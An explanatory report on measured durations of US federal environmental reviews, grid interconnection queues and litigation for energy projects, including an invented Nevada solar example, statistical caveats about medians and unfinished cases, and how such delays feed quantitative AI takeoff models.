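# How long permits, grid connections and lawsuits delay energy and industrial projects: the measured durations and their use in AI takeoff models

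## What the durations measure and why takeoff models need them

Building a large power plant, transmission line, mine or factory in the United States usually requires permits from several public agencies. A power plant also needs a contract to connect to the grid, and opponents can challenge many of the approvals in court. These steps often add years to the time needed for design and construction. People have long cited measurements of these durations in arguments about regulation. The measurements also matter for takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI could speed up research, production and economic growth. Modelers need them to estimate how long permits, grid connections and lawsuits would still delay projects if AI made design and labour abundant.

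### One power plant, step by step

A company that wants to build a solar plant with batteries on federal desert land in Nevada starts by choosing a site. Its staff survey the soil and wildlife and look for a nearby high-voltage line. Most datasets miss this stage because no agency has opened a file yet.

The company then applies to the Bureau of Land Management, the federal agency in charge of the land, for a right-of-way, or permission to use it. Because a federal agency now has a decision to make, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies. This 1969 law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before making them, but it does not require them to pick the least harmful option. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court as saying that NEPA "merely prohibits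 uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." A plant on private land that needs no federal permit and little or no federal money can avoid NEPA altogether, so statistics on federal reviews cover only part of what companies build.

NEPA has three levels of review:

- A categorical exclusion covers a type of action that normally has no significant effect, and the agency writes no study. About 95% of actions under NEPA or more take this route.
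- An environmental assessment is a short study, with a general deadline of one year, of whether the effects would be significant. About 4% of actions get one.
- An environmental impact statement (EIS) is the full study of a project with significant effects, including the alternatives to it. It has a general deadline of two years, and 1% of actions or fewer need one.

*The NEPA Process* (2026), a flowchart from the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees NEPA, shows the steps in an agency's decision. The agency first looks for a categorical exclusion that fits, then for a finished review it can reuse, and only then considers whether the project's effects would be significant.

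Suppose the solar plant would cover thousands of acres of tortoise habitat and needs an EIS. The bureau publishes a notice of intent, which starts the EIS and is the point from which its duration is measured, and asks the public for comments. Typically it then issues a draft, takes more comments and publishes the final EIS. The bureau then formally decides on the project in a record of decision. The EIS informs the separate decision on the right-of-way but does not itself grant or deny anything, and the state or county may require their own permits.

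While the bureau works, the company files an interconnection request, an application to connect to the transmission grid, with the grid operator, which runs the high-voltage network and keeps supply and demand in balance. In much of the country the grid operator is an independent body that serves several states, but in Nevada it is the local utility. The operator's engineers simulate how the plant would affect the network, identify the lines and substations that need upgrades, and estimate the cost. Other developers' requests are also waiting, so the process is usually called the interconnection queue. The studies end with an interconnection agreement, a contract between the developer and the grid operator. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, writes the rules that grid operators follow in these studies in most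 of the country, though not in Alaska, Hawaii or most of Texas.

Then a conservation group sues. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) explains that courts review only final agency actions and have held that a record of decision is one, so the group could not sue earlier. Until December 2026, most such suits went to a federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenges to agencies, and plaintiffs by default had six years to file. A judge who found the EIS inadequate could send it back for correction (remand), cancel the approval so that the agency had to issue it again (vacatur), or order work to stop (an injunction). According to the Congressional Research Service, courts regarded vacatur as the ordinary remedy but sometimes chose remand alone. Filing a suit does not stop construction, but it can still delay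 the project if lenders withhold money until the court rules.

Those rules changed on 3 December 2026, when the president signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law*, 2026). Plaintiffs now have 150 days to challenge an environmental review, only people who commented on the review may sue, and a court can only send a flawed review back to the agency, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026). Agencies have until June 2027 to rewrite their procedures. Geman (2026), in *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill*, reported that the bill the Senate passed also made issued permits harder to revoke and widened federal authority over some interstate power lines.

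The new filing deadline may matter less than it seems. Bookbinder (2026) pointed out in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*, a memo against the October version of the bill, that plaintiffs who have followed a review already try to file quickly. If so, the larger change is to the remedy, because the approval stays in force while the agency repairs its study. Either way, the existing lawsuit statistics reflect the old rules, so a model of the years after 2026 cannot use them without adjustment.

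The company orders the main transformer once the interconnection agreement has settled the technical requirements, and waits for a factory slot. Crews build the plant, the grid operator tests the connection, and the plant reaches commercial operation when it starts to sell power.

### Where the clock starts and stops

A reported duration is the time between two recorded dates. In an invented timeline for the solar plant, the company starts its surveys in January 2027, and the bureau tells it in January 2028 that its right-of-way application is complete. The bureau issues the notice of intent in October 2028, the final EIS in October 2030 and the record of decision in January 2031. The environmental review takes two years if measured from the notice of intent to the final EIS, two years and three months from the notice of intent to the record of decision, or three years from the complete application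 to the record of decision. For the company, the process takes four years from the start of its surveys.

Legal deadlines have the same ambiguity. The U.S. Code, as it read before the December 2026 act, counts the two years for an EIS from the earliest of three events: the agency decides that the project needs an EIS, tells a right-of-way applicant that the application is complete, or publishes the notice of intent. Under that rule, the bureau's deadline fell no later than January 2030. Unless it had granted itself an extension, the bureau finished at least nine months late, even though the review took exactly two years from the notice of intent.

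The end point also varies. In 2020 the Council on Environmental Quality measured reviews up to the record of decision. Its *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) stops at the final EIS, on the grounds that other matters can delay the decision after the analysis is complete and that the statutory deadline also ends there. This is reasonable for judging how fast agencies write studies but wrong for a takeoff model, because a company cannot start building with only a final EIS.

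Work can also shift to before the measured period begins. If the bureau asks for more surveys before it publishes the notice of intent, the measured review gets shorter but the plant opens no sooner. The Council did not subtract pauses, because agencies have not tracked them consistently, so a four-year review may include a year in which the developer redesigned the project or ran short of money. Dates from different agencies may become harder to compare in future, because each agency now sets its own procedures under the statute. The Council removed its government-wide NEPA regulations by an interim rule issued in February 2025, which took effect that April, and a final rule followed in January 2026 (Council on Environmental Quality, 2026).

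### Medians, means and unfinished projects

If five reviews last 1, 2, 2, 3 and 12 years, the median (the middle value) is 2 years, but the mean is 4 because the longest review pulls it up. This distribution is right-skewed, meaning that most values are low and a few are much higher. If a reform cut the longest review from 12 years to 7, the mean would fall to 3 and the median would stay at 2.

The Council on Environmental Quality prefers the median as the measure of a typical review, and it is the better guide for a developer who wants to know what to expect. But the median doesn't show the risk of a very long review, and it can't be used to calculate an agency's workload. An office that finishes ten reviews a year, at a mean of four years each, has about forty open at any time in a steady state. If the median is two years, using it in place of the mean would give only twenty. A takeoff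 model needs both the median and the mean, and preferably the whole distribution.

Medians can also shift because the mix of cases changes. The Congressional Research Service's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) of 2026* (2026) notes that the bill, as introduced, let agencies combine categorical exclusions and accept equivalent state or tribal reviews in place of their own. Suppose five EISs would have taken 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years, and the two quickest projects now need no EIS. The median of the remaining three is 4 years, up from 3, though no project has slowed down.

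The worst distortion comes from projects that never finish or have not finished yet. Suppose ten developers file interconnection requests in the same year. Three give up within a year, three connect their plants after 2, 3 and 4 years, and the last four are still waiting after six years. The median wait for the finished projects is 3 years. But fewer than half of the seven developers who stayed in the queue have connected, so the median for that group is longer than six years, and its exact length is not yet known.

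Survival analysis, a set of methods from medical statistics, deals with this by counting unfinished cases up to the point when they were last observed. In the example, seven projects are waiting when the first one finishes, which leaves six sevenths. One of those six finishes next, then one of the remaining five, so four sevenths, or 57%, are still waiting at the end of year six. The Council on Environmental Quality suggests this method for judging recent reforms because its own figures group reviews by the year they ended. Grouping finished reviews by the year they began can mislead just as badly, because any review that began in January 2025 and finished by December 2026 must have taken less than two years, however long the unfinished ones take.

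The simple method of survival analysis drops the three developers who gave up at the point when they leave, which assumes they would have waited about as long as everybody else. That is doubtful if they left because the grid operator had quoted them a ruinous price for upgrades. A model of how much capacity gets built should therefore include the completion rate as a separate number, which in the example is three out of ten after six years.

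### From single steps to a whole project

A serial step cannot start until another has finished. For example, the conservation group cannot sue over the record of decision before the bureau signs it. The critical path is the longest chain of serial steps, which sets the total duration of the project. The table lists an invented duration for each step of the solar plant and assumes that the lenders wait for the court to rule.

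| Step | Who controls the pace | Starts after | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site choice and surveys | Company | – | 1 |
| Environmental review, to record of decision | Bureau of Land Management | Site choice | 3 |
| Grid studies, to interconnection agreement | Utility, under FERC's rules | Site choice | 4 |
| Lawsuit | Federal court | Record of decision | 2 |
| Transformer order and delivery | Manufacturer | Interconnection agreement | 2 |
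| Construction | Company | Lawsuit and transformer delivery | 1 |

The steps add up to 13 years, but the plant takes 8 because some of them overlap. The critical path, the longest chain of steps, runs through the site, the grid studies, the transformer and construction (1 + 4 + 2 + 1 years). The chain through the review and the lawsuit takes 7 years. Congress could therefore cut the environmental review from three years to one without the plant opening any sooner. If the utility cut its studies from four years to one, the plant would open only one year sooner, because the chain through the review and the lawsuit would then be the longest.

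A delay is compressible if more staff, better tools, money or a change of law can shorten it. An example is the months a draft environmental impact statement (EIS) spends waiting for the bureau's only qualified biologist. A survey that has to follow a species through all four seasons is much harder to shorten.

Latency is the time one project takes to get through the process, which is eight years for the solar plant. Throughput is the number or capacity of projects that get through per year, such as twenty interconnection agreements. Once a queue forms, each affects the other. Suppose the utility can study twenty requests a year and receives twenty. If AI tools make applications so easy to prepare that sixty arrive each year, and nobody withdraws, the backlog grows by forty a year. After three years, a new applicant has 120 requests ahead of it and waits six years for its study to begin,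 even though the utility still studies twenty requests a year.

In a takeoff model without these quantities, investment becomes working capacity immediately, or after a construction time that shrinks as AI improves. Growth models can represent the missing time as a lag between investment and output. This requires the latency of the critical path, a ceiling on throughput, and an estimate of which delays AI could shorten. In the invented case, if AI reduced site work and construction to almost nothing, the plant would still take six years. Instant delivery of the transformer would reduce that to five, all spent waiting for the bureau and the court.

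## Federal environmental impact statements, 2010 to 2026

The invented solar plant took two years and three months to get from its notice of intent to its record of decision, and real projects take about as long. For environmental impact statements (EISs) that federal agencies finished between 2021 and 2024, the median time between those two dates was 2.5 years and the mean was 3.8 years, according to an endnote in the Council on Environmental Quality's January 2025 study. Two other figures are also correct but measure different things: the study's headline figure of 2.2 years, and the 4.5 years from an earlier edition that many people in the permitting debate still quote.

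### What the Council counted

The Council started with the final EISs that agencies published between January 2010 and December 2024, and looked up the other dates in the Federal Register and on agency websites. It excluded supplemental statements, which update an earlier EIS; adoptions, in which one agency reuses another's EIS; and reviews that it knew an agency had withdrawn or cancelled. That left 1,903 EISs. The endnotes are inconsistent about whether these include statements that states prepared on behalf of a federal agency.

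These exclusions make the process look somewhat quicker than it is for developers. Agencies issued final supplements for 106 actions between 2019 and 2024, and the data omit the time these added. The data also omit projects that were abandoned during the review.

The Council changed the end point from the record of decision to the final EIS, which let it include reviews that had not yet led to a decision. Of the 1,903 projects, 1,768 had a signed decision by the end of November 2024. The median gap between the final EIS and the decision was 2.8 months, and the mean was 5.3 months. The Council's regulations generally required agencies to wait only 30 days, so the Council concluded that other factors were delaying decisions.

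| Year of final EIS | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median years, notice of intent to final EIS | 3.6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Share finished within two years | 24% | 30% | 39% | 41% | 33% | 41% |

The trend is smoother over four-year periods. The median fell from 3.5 years in 2013–2016 to 3.1 years in 2017–2020 and 2.4 years in 2021–2024, while the share of reviews that took two years or less rose from 21% to 27% and then 39%. The decline is smaller when measured from 2010. The Council put the 2024 median 20% below that of 2010, which implies a 2010 median of roughly 2.8 years. Reviews therefore slowed in the first half of the 2010s, and part of the later improvement only reversed this.

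### Why 4.5 years and 2.2 years are both correct

The older figure, from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020), is the mean time from the notice of intent to the record of decision for 1,276 EISs. The newer figure is the median time to the final EIS and covers only 2024. Changing the statistic, endpoint and years one at a time shows how much each contributes to the difference between the two figures.

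| Statistic | End point | Final EIS published | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Record of decision | 2010–2018 | 4.5 |
| Median | Record of decision | 2010–2018 | 3.5 |
| Median | Final EIS | 2010–2018 | 3.2 |
| Median | Final EIS | 2024 | 2.2 |

The two headline figures differ by 2.3 years. The switch to a median and the earlier end point account for 1.3 years of this, and only one year reflects a difference between the reviews themselves.

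The median time for an environmental impact statement, measured to the record of decision, fell from 3.5 years in 2010–2018 to 2.5 years in 2021–2024. The mean fell less, from 4.5 to 3.8 years, because very long reviews remained common. These figures are the most useful for a takeoff model because they use the same end point for both periods.

People often quote these figures without saying which years they cover or whether they are means or medians. In a 2026 handout, *Permitting Reform to Deliver Critical Infrastructure*, ACEC, a trade association of engineering firms, told Congress that the average EIS "now exceeds 4.5 years", but that average covers reviews that ended in 2018 or earlier. E&E News' *EPA floats changes to NEPA implementation rules* (June 2026) gave an average of 2.8 years for recent statements, but that number is the Council's median for 2019–2024. A modeler who mistook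 it for a mean would underestimate how many reviews agencies have open at once.

### The slowest reviews

Agencies finished 118 of the 1,903 EISs within a year and another 424 in their second year, or 28% in total. At the other end, 15 took between 13 and 14 years. The Council on Environmental Quality measured the 1,276 reviews from 2010–2018 up to the record of decision. A quarter took less than 2.2 years and a quarter took more than 6.0 years. Eighty-four, or about 7%, took more than ten years, and the two longest took 21 and 25 years.

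The Council's chart groups these reviews into one-year bands. If each review lasted the midpoint of its band, the slowest quarter accounts for about half of the combined duration of all the reviews. A reform that speeds up only routine cases would therefore shorten the median considerably but reduce the total backlog much less.

The National Association of Environmental Professionals makes its own count, which shows longer durations for 2024 than the Council's. Nicholson (2025), in *2024 Annual NEPA Report*, gives a median of 2.8 years and a mean of 4.4 years from the notice of intent to the final EIS, for 122 statements. This count includes supplements, which probably explains some of the gap with the Council's 2.2 years, though the report does not test that. The report's text mistakenly gives 52.5% as the share of statements finished within two years, but the accompanying table gives 33%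 for two years and 52.5% for three.

In the same table, about 10% of the 2024 statements took more than ten years, twice the average share for 1997–2023. One year is a small sample, and completing a long-delayed statement raises that year's share. Still, these figures show no sign that very long reviews have become less common as the median has fallen.

Agencies also write far fewer statements than they used to. According to Nicholson, they published 306 final EISs in 2004, the peak year, but only 78 in 2023 and 123 in 2024. Reviews may have become faster partly because each office had fewer of them, though these counts don't establish that. This matters for takeoff models because an industrial boom would increase applications again. The recent medians, which come from low-volume years, don't show how agencies would handle several times as many projects.

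### What the Council's study cannot explain

The Council on Environmental Quality listed possible reasons why some reviews take so long, including project changes, funding problems and community concerns, but did not measure any of them. Its durations include pauses, so they overstate how long agencies actively worked on the reviews.

In 2010–2018, 58% of the mean duration, or two years and eight months, passed between the notice of intent and the draft EIS, before the public had a draft to comment on. Going from the draft to the final EIS, which includes answering public comments, took another 32%, and the wait for the decision took 9%. The data do not separate time spent on field surveys and analysis from time spent waiting.

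The study is also weak evidence about reforms, because many of the reviews that ended in 2021–2024 had started before the reforms. A typical EIS from late 2024, for example, began in 2022, before Congress set the deadlines in June 2023. On the day the study came out, the White House (2025), in *New Data Shows Biden-Harris Administration Improved Speed of Federal Permitting*, presented the shorter times as proof that its approach was effective. The Council was more cautious and expected the full effects to take several more years to show.

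### Differences between agencies

The government-wide median combines very different documents. The Forest Service, the Bureau of Land Management and the Federal Highway Administration produced 44% of the EISs in the 2010–2018 sample, and many of these were for forest plans or roads. The table compares agencies that matter for energy and industry with two that mostly handle other work. The 2024 medians come from Nicholson and only measure time up to the final EIS, so they should be a few months shorter than the older ones even if the pace of reviews had not changed.

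| Lead agency | Typical subjects | EISs, 2010–2018 | Median to decision (years) | EISs, 2024 | Median to final EIS (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | Gas pipelines, export terminals, dams | 34 | 2.3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Nuclear plants and fuel | 40 | 2.6 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Bureau of Land Management | Solar, wind, mines and lines on federal land | 143 | 3.8 | 31 | 2.1 |
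| Army Corps of Engineers | Work in rivers and wetlands | 111 | 5.3 | 8 | 3.5 |
| Forest Service | Forest plans and projects | 299 | 2.9 | 14 | 5.9 |
| Federal Highway Administration | Roads and bridges | 124 | 6.7 | 6 | 5.2 |

Many of the 2024 samples are too small to show a trend. The largest is from the Bureau of Land Management, with a mean of 4.2 years and a median of about 2.1. A solar developer in Nevada could reasonably plan for two years, but a lender would want to allow for much longer.

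Short times at some agencies may also reflect work applicants do beforehand. The Council on Environmental Quality warned that some agencies publish the notice of intent only after considerable consultation and data collection, and that applicants must first supply much of the environmental information under some procedures.

### Solar and wind projects

The Council did not break its figures down by project type. For renewable energy, the best substitute is *How Long Does It Take?* (2025), by Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. It covers solar, wind and geothermal plants that completed a federal review between 2009 and 2023, including 32 solar and 16 onshore wind projects with a full EIS. The mean time from notice of intent to record of decision was 27 months for solar and 45 months for wind.

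These are means up to the decision, so the right comparison is the 54-month (4.5-year) mean for all EISs, not the 2.2-year median. Solar reviews took half as long as that mean, and wind reviews took only slightly less time than the mean.

Zapatka and Landau (2026), in *NEPA by the Numbers*, found a similar advantage for solar in a different dataset. Working with the Clean Air Task Force, a non-profit, they used dates that software had extracted from a large collection of federal review documents. The median solar EIS took 21 months from initiation to decision, compared with 33 months for all low-carbon energy, a category that also includes power lines and nuclear technology. The sample is incomplete because many documents lacked a usable start or end date.

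About 70% of the solar projects in the Resources for the Future study finished their review within one to two years, and 11 took longer. Four of the 11 were delayed because the developer changed the design or the company changed hands, in some cases through bankruptcy, as photovoltaic panels displaced an older technology that concentrates sunlight to make heat. Developers had to shrink and redesign four others because of environmental or tribal concerns. The agency's own process delayed only the remaining three. By contrast, a drawn-out agency process held up most of the slow wind projects. With only 11 slow solar projects, these counts are a rough guide, but they suggest that faster work by the agency would have helped only some of those projects.

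Much of the waiting took place outside the formal review. Of 21 solar projects with a known application date, 12 waited more than two years for the notice of intent. After the record of decision, developers also need a notice to proceed from the Bureau of Land Management before they can start construction. This notice confirms that the developer has an approved plan for meeting the conditions of its permit. Seven of 16 solar projects received it within a month, but the Desert Harvest project waited 78 months. The study doesn't establish how much of such waits came from the bureau and how much from developers who weren't ready to build.

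None of the 16 solar projects with complete dates reached full operation within five years of the first recorded step, and nine took at least seven years. The environmental review took a little over two years on average, so for most projects it was less than half the wait. Financing, lawsuits and grid connections all contributed to the rest, but the institute could not measure how much was due to grid connections because project names in the queue data did not match its own records.

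The sample also excludes projects that did not reach a decision, and it covers only a small part of the industry. Plants that went through federal review made up roughly 10% of the solar capacity and 3.7% of the wind capacity that the country added from 2010 to 2023. Developers may have avoided federal land because they feared a long review, and the measured durations do not account for projects they never proposed.

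### Reusing reviews and writing shorter ones

An agency can save time by first studying a whole region or programme in a programmatic review, then building on it in a tiered review of each project. Zapatka and Landau found a median of 593 days for a tiered EIS, compared with 1,087 days for a standard one. The tiered figure excludes the programmatic review, which had a median of 914 days. The approach therefore saves time overall when many similar projects follow, as they would in an industrial boom. But the samples are small, and the ranges overlap a good deal.

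Most projects that need a study get an environmental assessment, which is shorter than an impact statement. The Council on Environmental Quality found no comprehensive government-wide data on how long these assessments take. It cited a Department of Transportation mean of 9.6 months for assessments that the department began and finished between 2021 and 2023. That mean is probably too low, because it excludes assessments that began in those years but finished later.

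Energy projects seem to take longer. Resources for the Future measured a mean of just under 23 months for 19 solar assessments and 14 months for 12 geothermal ones. Agencies did not have to publish a notice when they started an assessment, so the institute often counted from the developer's application, which included preparatory work that the EIS figures leave out. Zapatka and Landau give a median of 12 months for solar. For low-carbon energy as a whole, they give 10 months in one place and 421 days (nearly 14 months) for standard assessments in another. The evidence allows little more precision than a range of one to two years for a solar plant.

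### The deadlines of 2023

In June 2023 the Fiscal Responsibility Act added the first deadlines to NEPA, two years for an EIS and one year for an environmental assessment. The two years can start before the notice of intent, as in the Nevada solar plant example. After consulting the developer, an agency may extend a deadline by as much time as it needs to finish. If it misses the deadline, the developer can ask a court to step in, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under a July 2025 law, a developer who pays 125% of the cost of the review is entitled to an EIS within one year or an assessment within 180 days, according to the *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026), an unofficial online tracker.

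The two-year limit was ambitious, because only 39% of the EISs that agencies finished in 2021–2024 had taken two years or less, even counting from the notice of intent.

Agencies must report missed deadlines to Congress each year. The first combined report (Council on Environmental Quality, 2025) listed only two late EISs but 153 late assessments for the two years to 3 June 2025. The low EIS count is almost no evidence that agencies met their deadlines, because an EIS begun on the day the act took effect was not due until the last day of that period. Agencies also submitted their lists to the Council voluntarily, and the Department of the Interior, which publishes more EISs than any other department, does not appear in the table. An agency that extended a deadline and then met the new date had nothing to report.

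The count of late assessments is more informative because their one-year deadline had time to expire. The Army Corps of Engineers accounted for 85 of the 153 late assessments. Agencies often gave site-specific reasons for the delays. For example, the Council on Environmental Quality reported that the Air Force wanted to rebuild two entry gates at Beale Air Force Base in California and discovered wetlands missing from its maps. The Air Force also needed more time to consult other agencies and complete a study of protected species.

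Deadlines alone may not change much. *The Costs of Federal Permitting* (Bagley 2026) concludes that federal permitting substantially hinders construction, but that existing studies do not allow a reliable estimate of how much. Bagley attributes most of the cost to precautions that agencies and developers take in case a court rules against them. A time limit does not remove that risk, so agencies still have reason to study every conceivable objection, and they can do some of that work before the limit takes effect for a project. If Bagley is right, the change to court remedies in the December 2026 permitting act could affect durations more than the two-year limit has.

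### Reviews finished in 2025 and 2026

There is no official median for 2025 or 2026. The latest study of EIS timelines listed in the Council on Environmental Quality's *CEQ Publications and Reports* is from January 2025. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* adds filings from 2025 and 2026 to the Council's data and lists reviews still open in March 2026. But some of the added records lack a notice date, and the dashboard's duration figures exclude reviews without a record of decision.

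Zapatka and Landau had documents up to 2025, but they left the effect of the deadlines on durations for later work. They did measure document length, which the 2023 act also limits. Excluding appendices, the median energy EIS shrank from 260 to 212 pages after the act, but 35% still exceeded 300 pages, the act's limit for the most complex projects. Shorter documents may take less time to write, but agencies can move material into the appendices, which have no page limit.

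The Permitting Council is the federal office that tracks permits for some major infrastructure projects. Its *Quarterly Agency Performance Report* (2026) shows that agencies completed 27 reviews and authorizations for these projects in January–March 2026. One was the EIS for the Grassy Mountain mine, but the total also includes short assessments and a historic-preservation review for a broadband project, so it is not a count of EISs.

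Future medians will be hard to compare with the old ones because the mix of projects is changing. According to the White House's *Trump Administration NEPA Reforms* (2026), agencies have adopted 195 categorical exclusions since January 2025, including one for advanced nuclear reactors. Some projects that once needed a study will now go ahead without one. The Department of the Interior's emergency procedures aim to complete an EIS in about 28 days for certain energy projects, but not for solar or wind. These will add some very short reviews to the data.

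For now, individual cases give a better idea of what agencies can do under the new deadline. TerraPower, a reactor company, applied to build a nuclear plant, Kemmerer Power Station Unit 1. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission published its notice of intent on 12 June 2024 with a 24-month schedule for the EIS. The draft came out on 18 June 2025, 12 months after the notice and about a month early. The median for that stage in the commission's 2010–2018 reviews was nearly 17 months.

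## Power plants waiting to connect to the grid

In the invented Nevada timeline, the grid studies took a year longer than the environmental review and were part of the critical path. Real developers who signed an interconnection agreement in 2025 had filed their request a median of well over three years earlier, and plants that reached commercial operation had waited a median of more than five years. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, took these figures from the July 2026 edition of *Queued Up*, an annual dataset from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

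At the end of 2025, the queues held 2,061 gigawatts (GW) of proposed power plants and storage. A gigawatt is about the output of one large nuclear reactor. All the power plants in the country had a total capacity of about 1,320 GW at the end of 2024. Most of these proposed projects will never open. Of the capacity developers requested between 2000 and 2020, 13% was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%.

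### From request to operation

The Nevada solar plant went through the main steps: an interconnection request, grid studies, an agreement and construction. A developer pays a deposit with the request. During the studies, the grid operator and the owner of the lines assign the cost of each grid upgrade to the developers whose plants make it necessary. After the agreement, the owner of the lines builds the upgrades while the developer builds the plant.

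Developers can withdraw at any point. In most regions they don't know the cost of the upgrades when they apply, and the estimate can change during the studies. Campbell, Gramlich and colleagues (2026) argue in *Generator Interconnection Interim Progress Report* that developers therefore use the queue to find out which of their projects could make money. This matters more as connection costs rise, and they more than doubled in a decade, according to Gorman, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues.

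### How one withdrawal delays other projects

Suppose developers A, B and C each want to connect a 200-megawatt (MW) plant to the same substation, which has room for 300 MW. The grid operator studies the plants in the order the developers applied. A's plant fits, so A pays nothing for upgrades. B's plant would overload the substation, so B has to pay $60 million for a transformer that adds 400 MW of room. C's plant fits into the extra room, so C pays nothing.

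B then withdraws, because the plant can't earn back $60 million. Without the transformer, the substation has only 100 MW left after A connects, so the study for C is now wrong. The operator has to repeat it, and C gets the $60 million bill. If C also withdraws, the operator has to restudy the next project in line.

In mid-2024, the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid on much of the Great Plains, was restudying groups of connection requests for every year from 2018 to 2023, according to Campbell and colleagues. SPP put off reviewing new applications because new studies would have rested on very uncertain assumptions.

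Late withdrawals are especially disruptive because studies of other projects already rely on the withdrawn project. In 2024, more than a third of withdrawals with a recorded stage came during the detailed design of the upgrades or at the agreement stage, but the stage is recorded for only a third of withdrawn projects.

*An Empirical Analysis of the Interconnection Queue*, an economics working paper, finds that a longer queue raises the average waiting time and that high connection costs are a key reason developers withdraw. In its simulations, developers completed more capacity when some projects were removed from the queue, because the others moved faster. A flat entry fee had a similar effect. These results support making the wait in a takeoff model depend on the number of applications, as in the earlier example of the utility's growing backlog.

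### How long each stage takes

The previous edition of *Queued Up*, by Rand, Manderlink and colleagues (2025), covers data up to the end of 2024. The median time from connection request to operation rose from 22 months for plants that opened in 2008 to 36 months in 2015 and 55 months in 2024.

Much of the increase came in the stage after the grid studies. The median time from connection agreement to operation rose by 24 months, from 11 months for plants that opened in 2007 to 19 months in 2015 and 35 months in 2024. The median for the whole process has risen by 33 months since 2008. The comparison is rough because the agreement figures cover only 1,161 projects, from five regional operators and two utilities.

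California had some of the longest waits between connection agreement and operation. The typical solar project that opened there after 2018 took more than four years. Rand and colleagues attribute this largely to problems outside the connection process, such as finding a buyer for the power, getting permits and waiting for new transmission lines. The time from request to operation therefore covers the whole project, and the grid operator caused only part of it.

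Campbell and colleagues report the reasons two grid operators have published for delays after the connection agreement. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, recorded why construction milestones changed between 2023 and 2025. Permits accounted for 29% of the changes, supply chains for 23%, testing for 9%, other problems on the power plant's side for 28%, and other problems on the line owner's side for 11%. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, attributed about 40% of delays to the owners of transmission lines, 18% to regulation and 8% to supply chains. The two operators use different categories, but the shares differ enough that a modeler shouldn't apply one region's to the whole country.

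The figures for the two stages also come from different groups of projects at any one time. A plant that opened in 2024 may have signed its agreement in 2021, after studies that began in 2019. Developers who signed in 2025 had already waited well over three years. If they also need the 35 months typical of plants that opened in 2024, their total wait will exceed six years.

Size makes a large difference, as these medians from Rand and colleagues show:

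| Plant size | Request to agreement (months) | Request to operation (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 MW | 12 | 18 |
| 5 to 20 MW | 18 | 32 |
| 100 to 200 MW | About 30 | 49 |
| Over 200 MW | About 30 | 56 |

The first column covers agreements since 2005, and the second covers plants that opened from 2010 to 2024. The time to an agreement jumps at 20 MW, where FERC's simpler procedure for small generators ends, and hardly changes above that size. Larger plants above 20 MW take longer mainly because of what happens after the agreement. A model of large new power plants should use the bottom rows, since the overall median includes many small projects.

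The wait also varies by technology. Solar plants with batteries and wind farms usually take the longest from request to operation. Stand-alone batteries tend to open fastest once they have a connection agreement.

### How many projects get finished

By the end of 2024, developers had completed 19% of the projects for which they requested grid connections between 2000 and 2019, but only 13% of the capacity, because large projects fail more often. By capacity, the completion rate was 17% for gas, 15% for wind, 9% for solar and 5% for batteries. Texas had the highest regional rate, at 22%, and New York the lowest, at 8%.

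A signed grid connection agreement improves a project's odds of completion, but many projects still withdraw after signing. Of the capacity with agreements from 2000 to 2021, 42% was operating by the end of 2024 and developers had withdrawn 43%. The remaining 15% was still under development or on hold, so the final completion rate for this group will be between 42% and 57%.

A model of future construction can't use these rates directly, because the 13% comes from a period when speculative requests were cheap. If higher deposits stop developers from filing five requests for every plant they intend to build, the completion rate will rise even if the number of finished plants stays the same. It is safer to check the model against the capacity that opens each year.

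Zhang and Talley (2026), in *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025*, count roughly 488 GW of projects with signed grid connection agreements at the end of 2025 and at least 50 GW that began operating during the year. At that pace, the signed projects would take almost ten years to build, or nearly six if developers withdrew 40% of the capacity. Signing more agreements would not by itself raise construction much while plants that already have agreements are waiting for permits, equipment and network upgrades.

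### Why the published figures disagree

Zhang and Talley work for Interconnection.fyi, a company that tracks queue data and supplies it for *Queued Up*. They reported a median wait of 5.1 years for plants that opened in 2024, half a year more than the 55 months in *Queued Up*, and 5.9 years for plants that opened in 2025. A few months later, Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) gave a median of 5.5 years for 2025 and 4.8 years for plants that opened in the first half of 2026.

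The evidence for that fall is weak, though the fall may be real. The company's figure for 2025 changed by 0.4 years between the two publications, more than half the size of the fall. Half a year is also short enough for a few groups of fast projects to shift the median. Plants that opened in early 2026 after a typical wait had filed their requests in 2021, before the recent reforms, so the new rules can explain at most part of the change.

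Many of the disagreements come from missing dates. Rand and colleagues had usable operation dates for 72% of operating projects and agreement dates for 61% of projects with an agreement. In PJM, only 15% of agreements had a date. The sample for the full wait contains no projects from MISO or New England, although MISO had 492 operating projects in the wider dataset.

Texas accounted for about a third of the projects used to measure the full wait in 2020 and 55% in 2024. Because Texas connects plants faster than most regions, the 55-month median for 2024 probably understates the wait elsewhere. Among the projects used to measure the time to an agreement, Texas's share rose from 31% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, while PJM supplied no dates for either year. The time to an agreement fell slightly in 2024, but the change in the sample could explain that even if no operator worked faster.

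Estimates of the queue's size differ by source. For June 2026, Interconnection.fyi counted 1,919 GW and S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW. All three estimates of the change during 2025 show a decline, of 7% in FERC's *2025 State of the Markets Report* (2026), 10% in *Queued Up* and 13% according to Zhang and Talley. Modelers shouldn't rely on small differences between sources.

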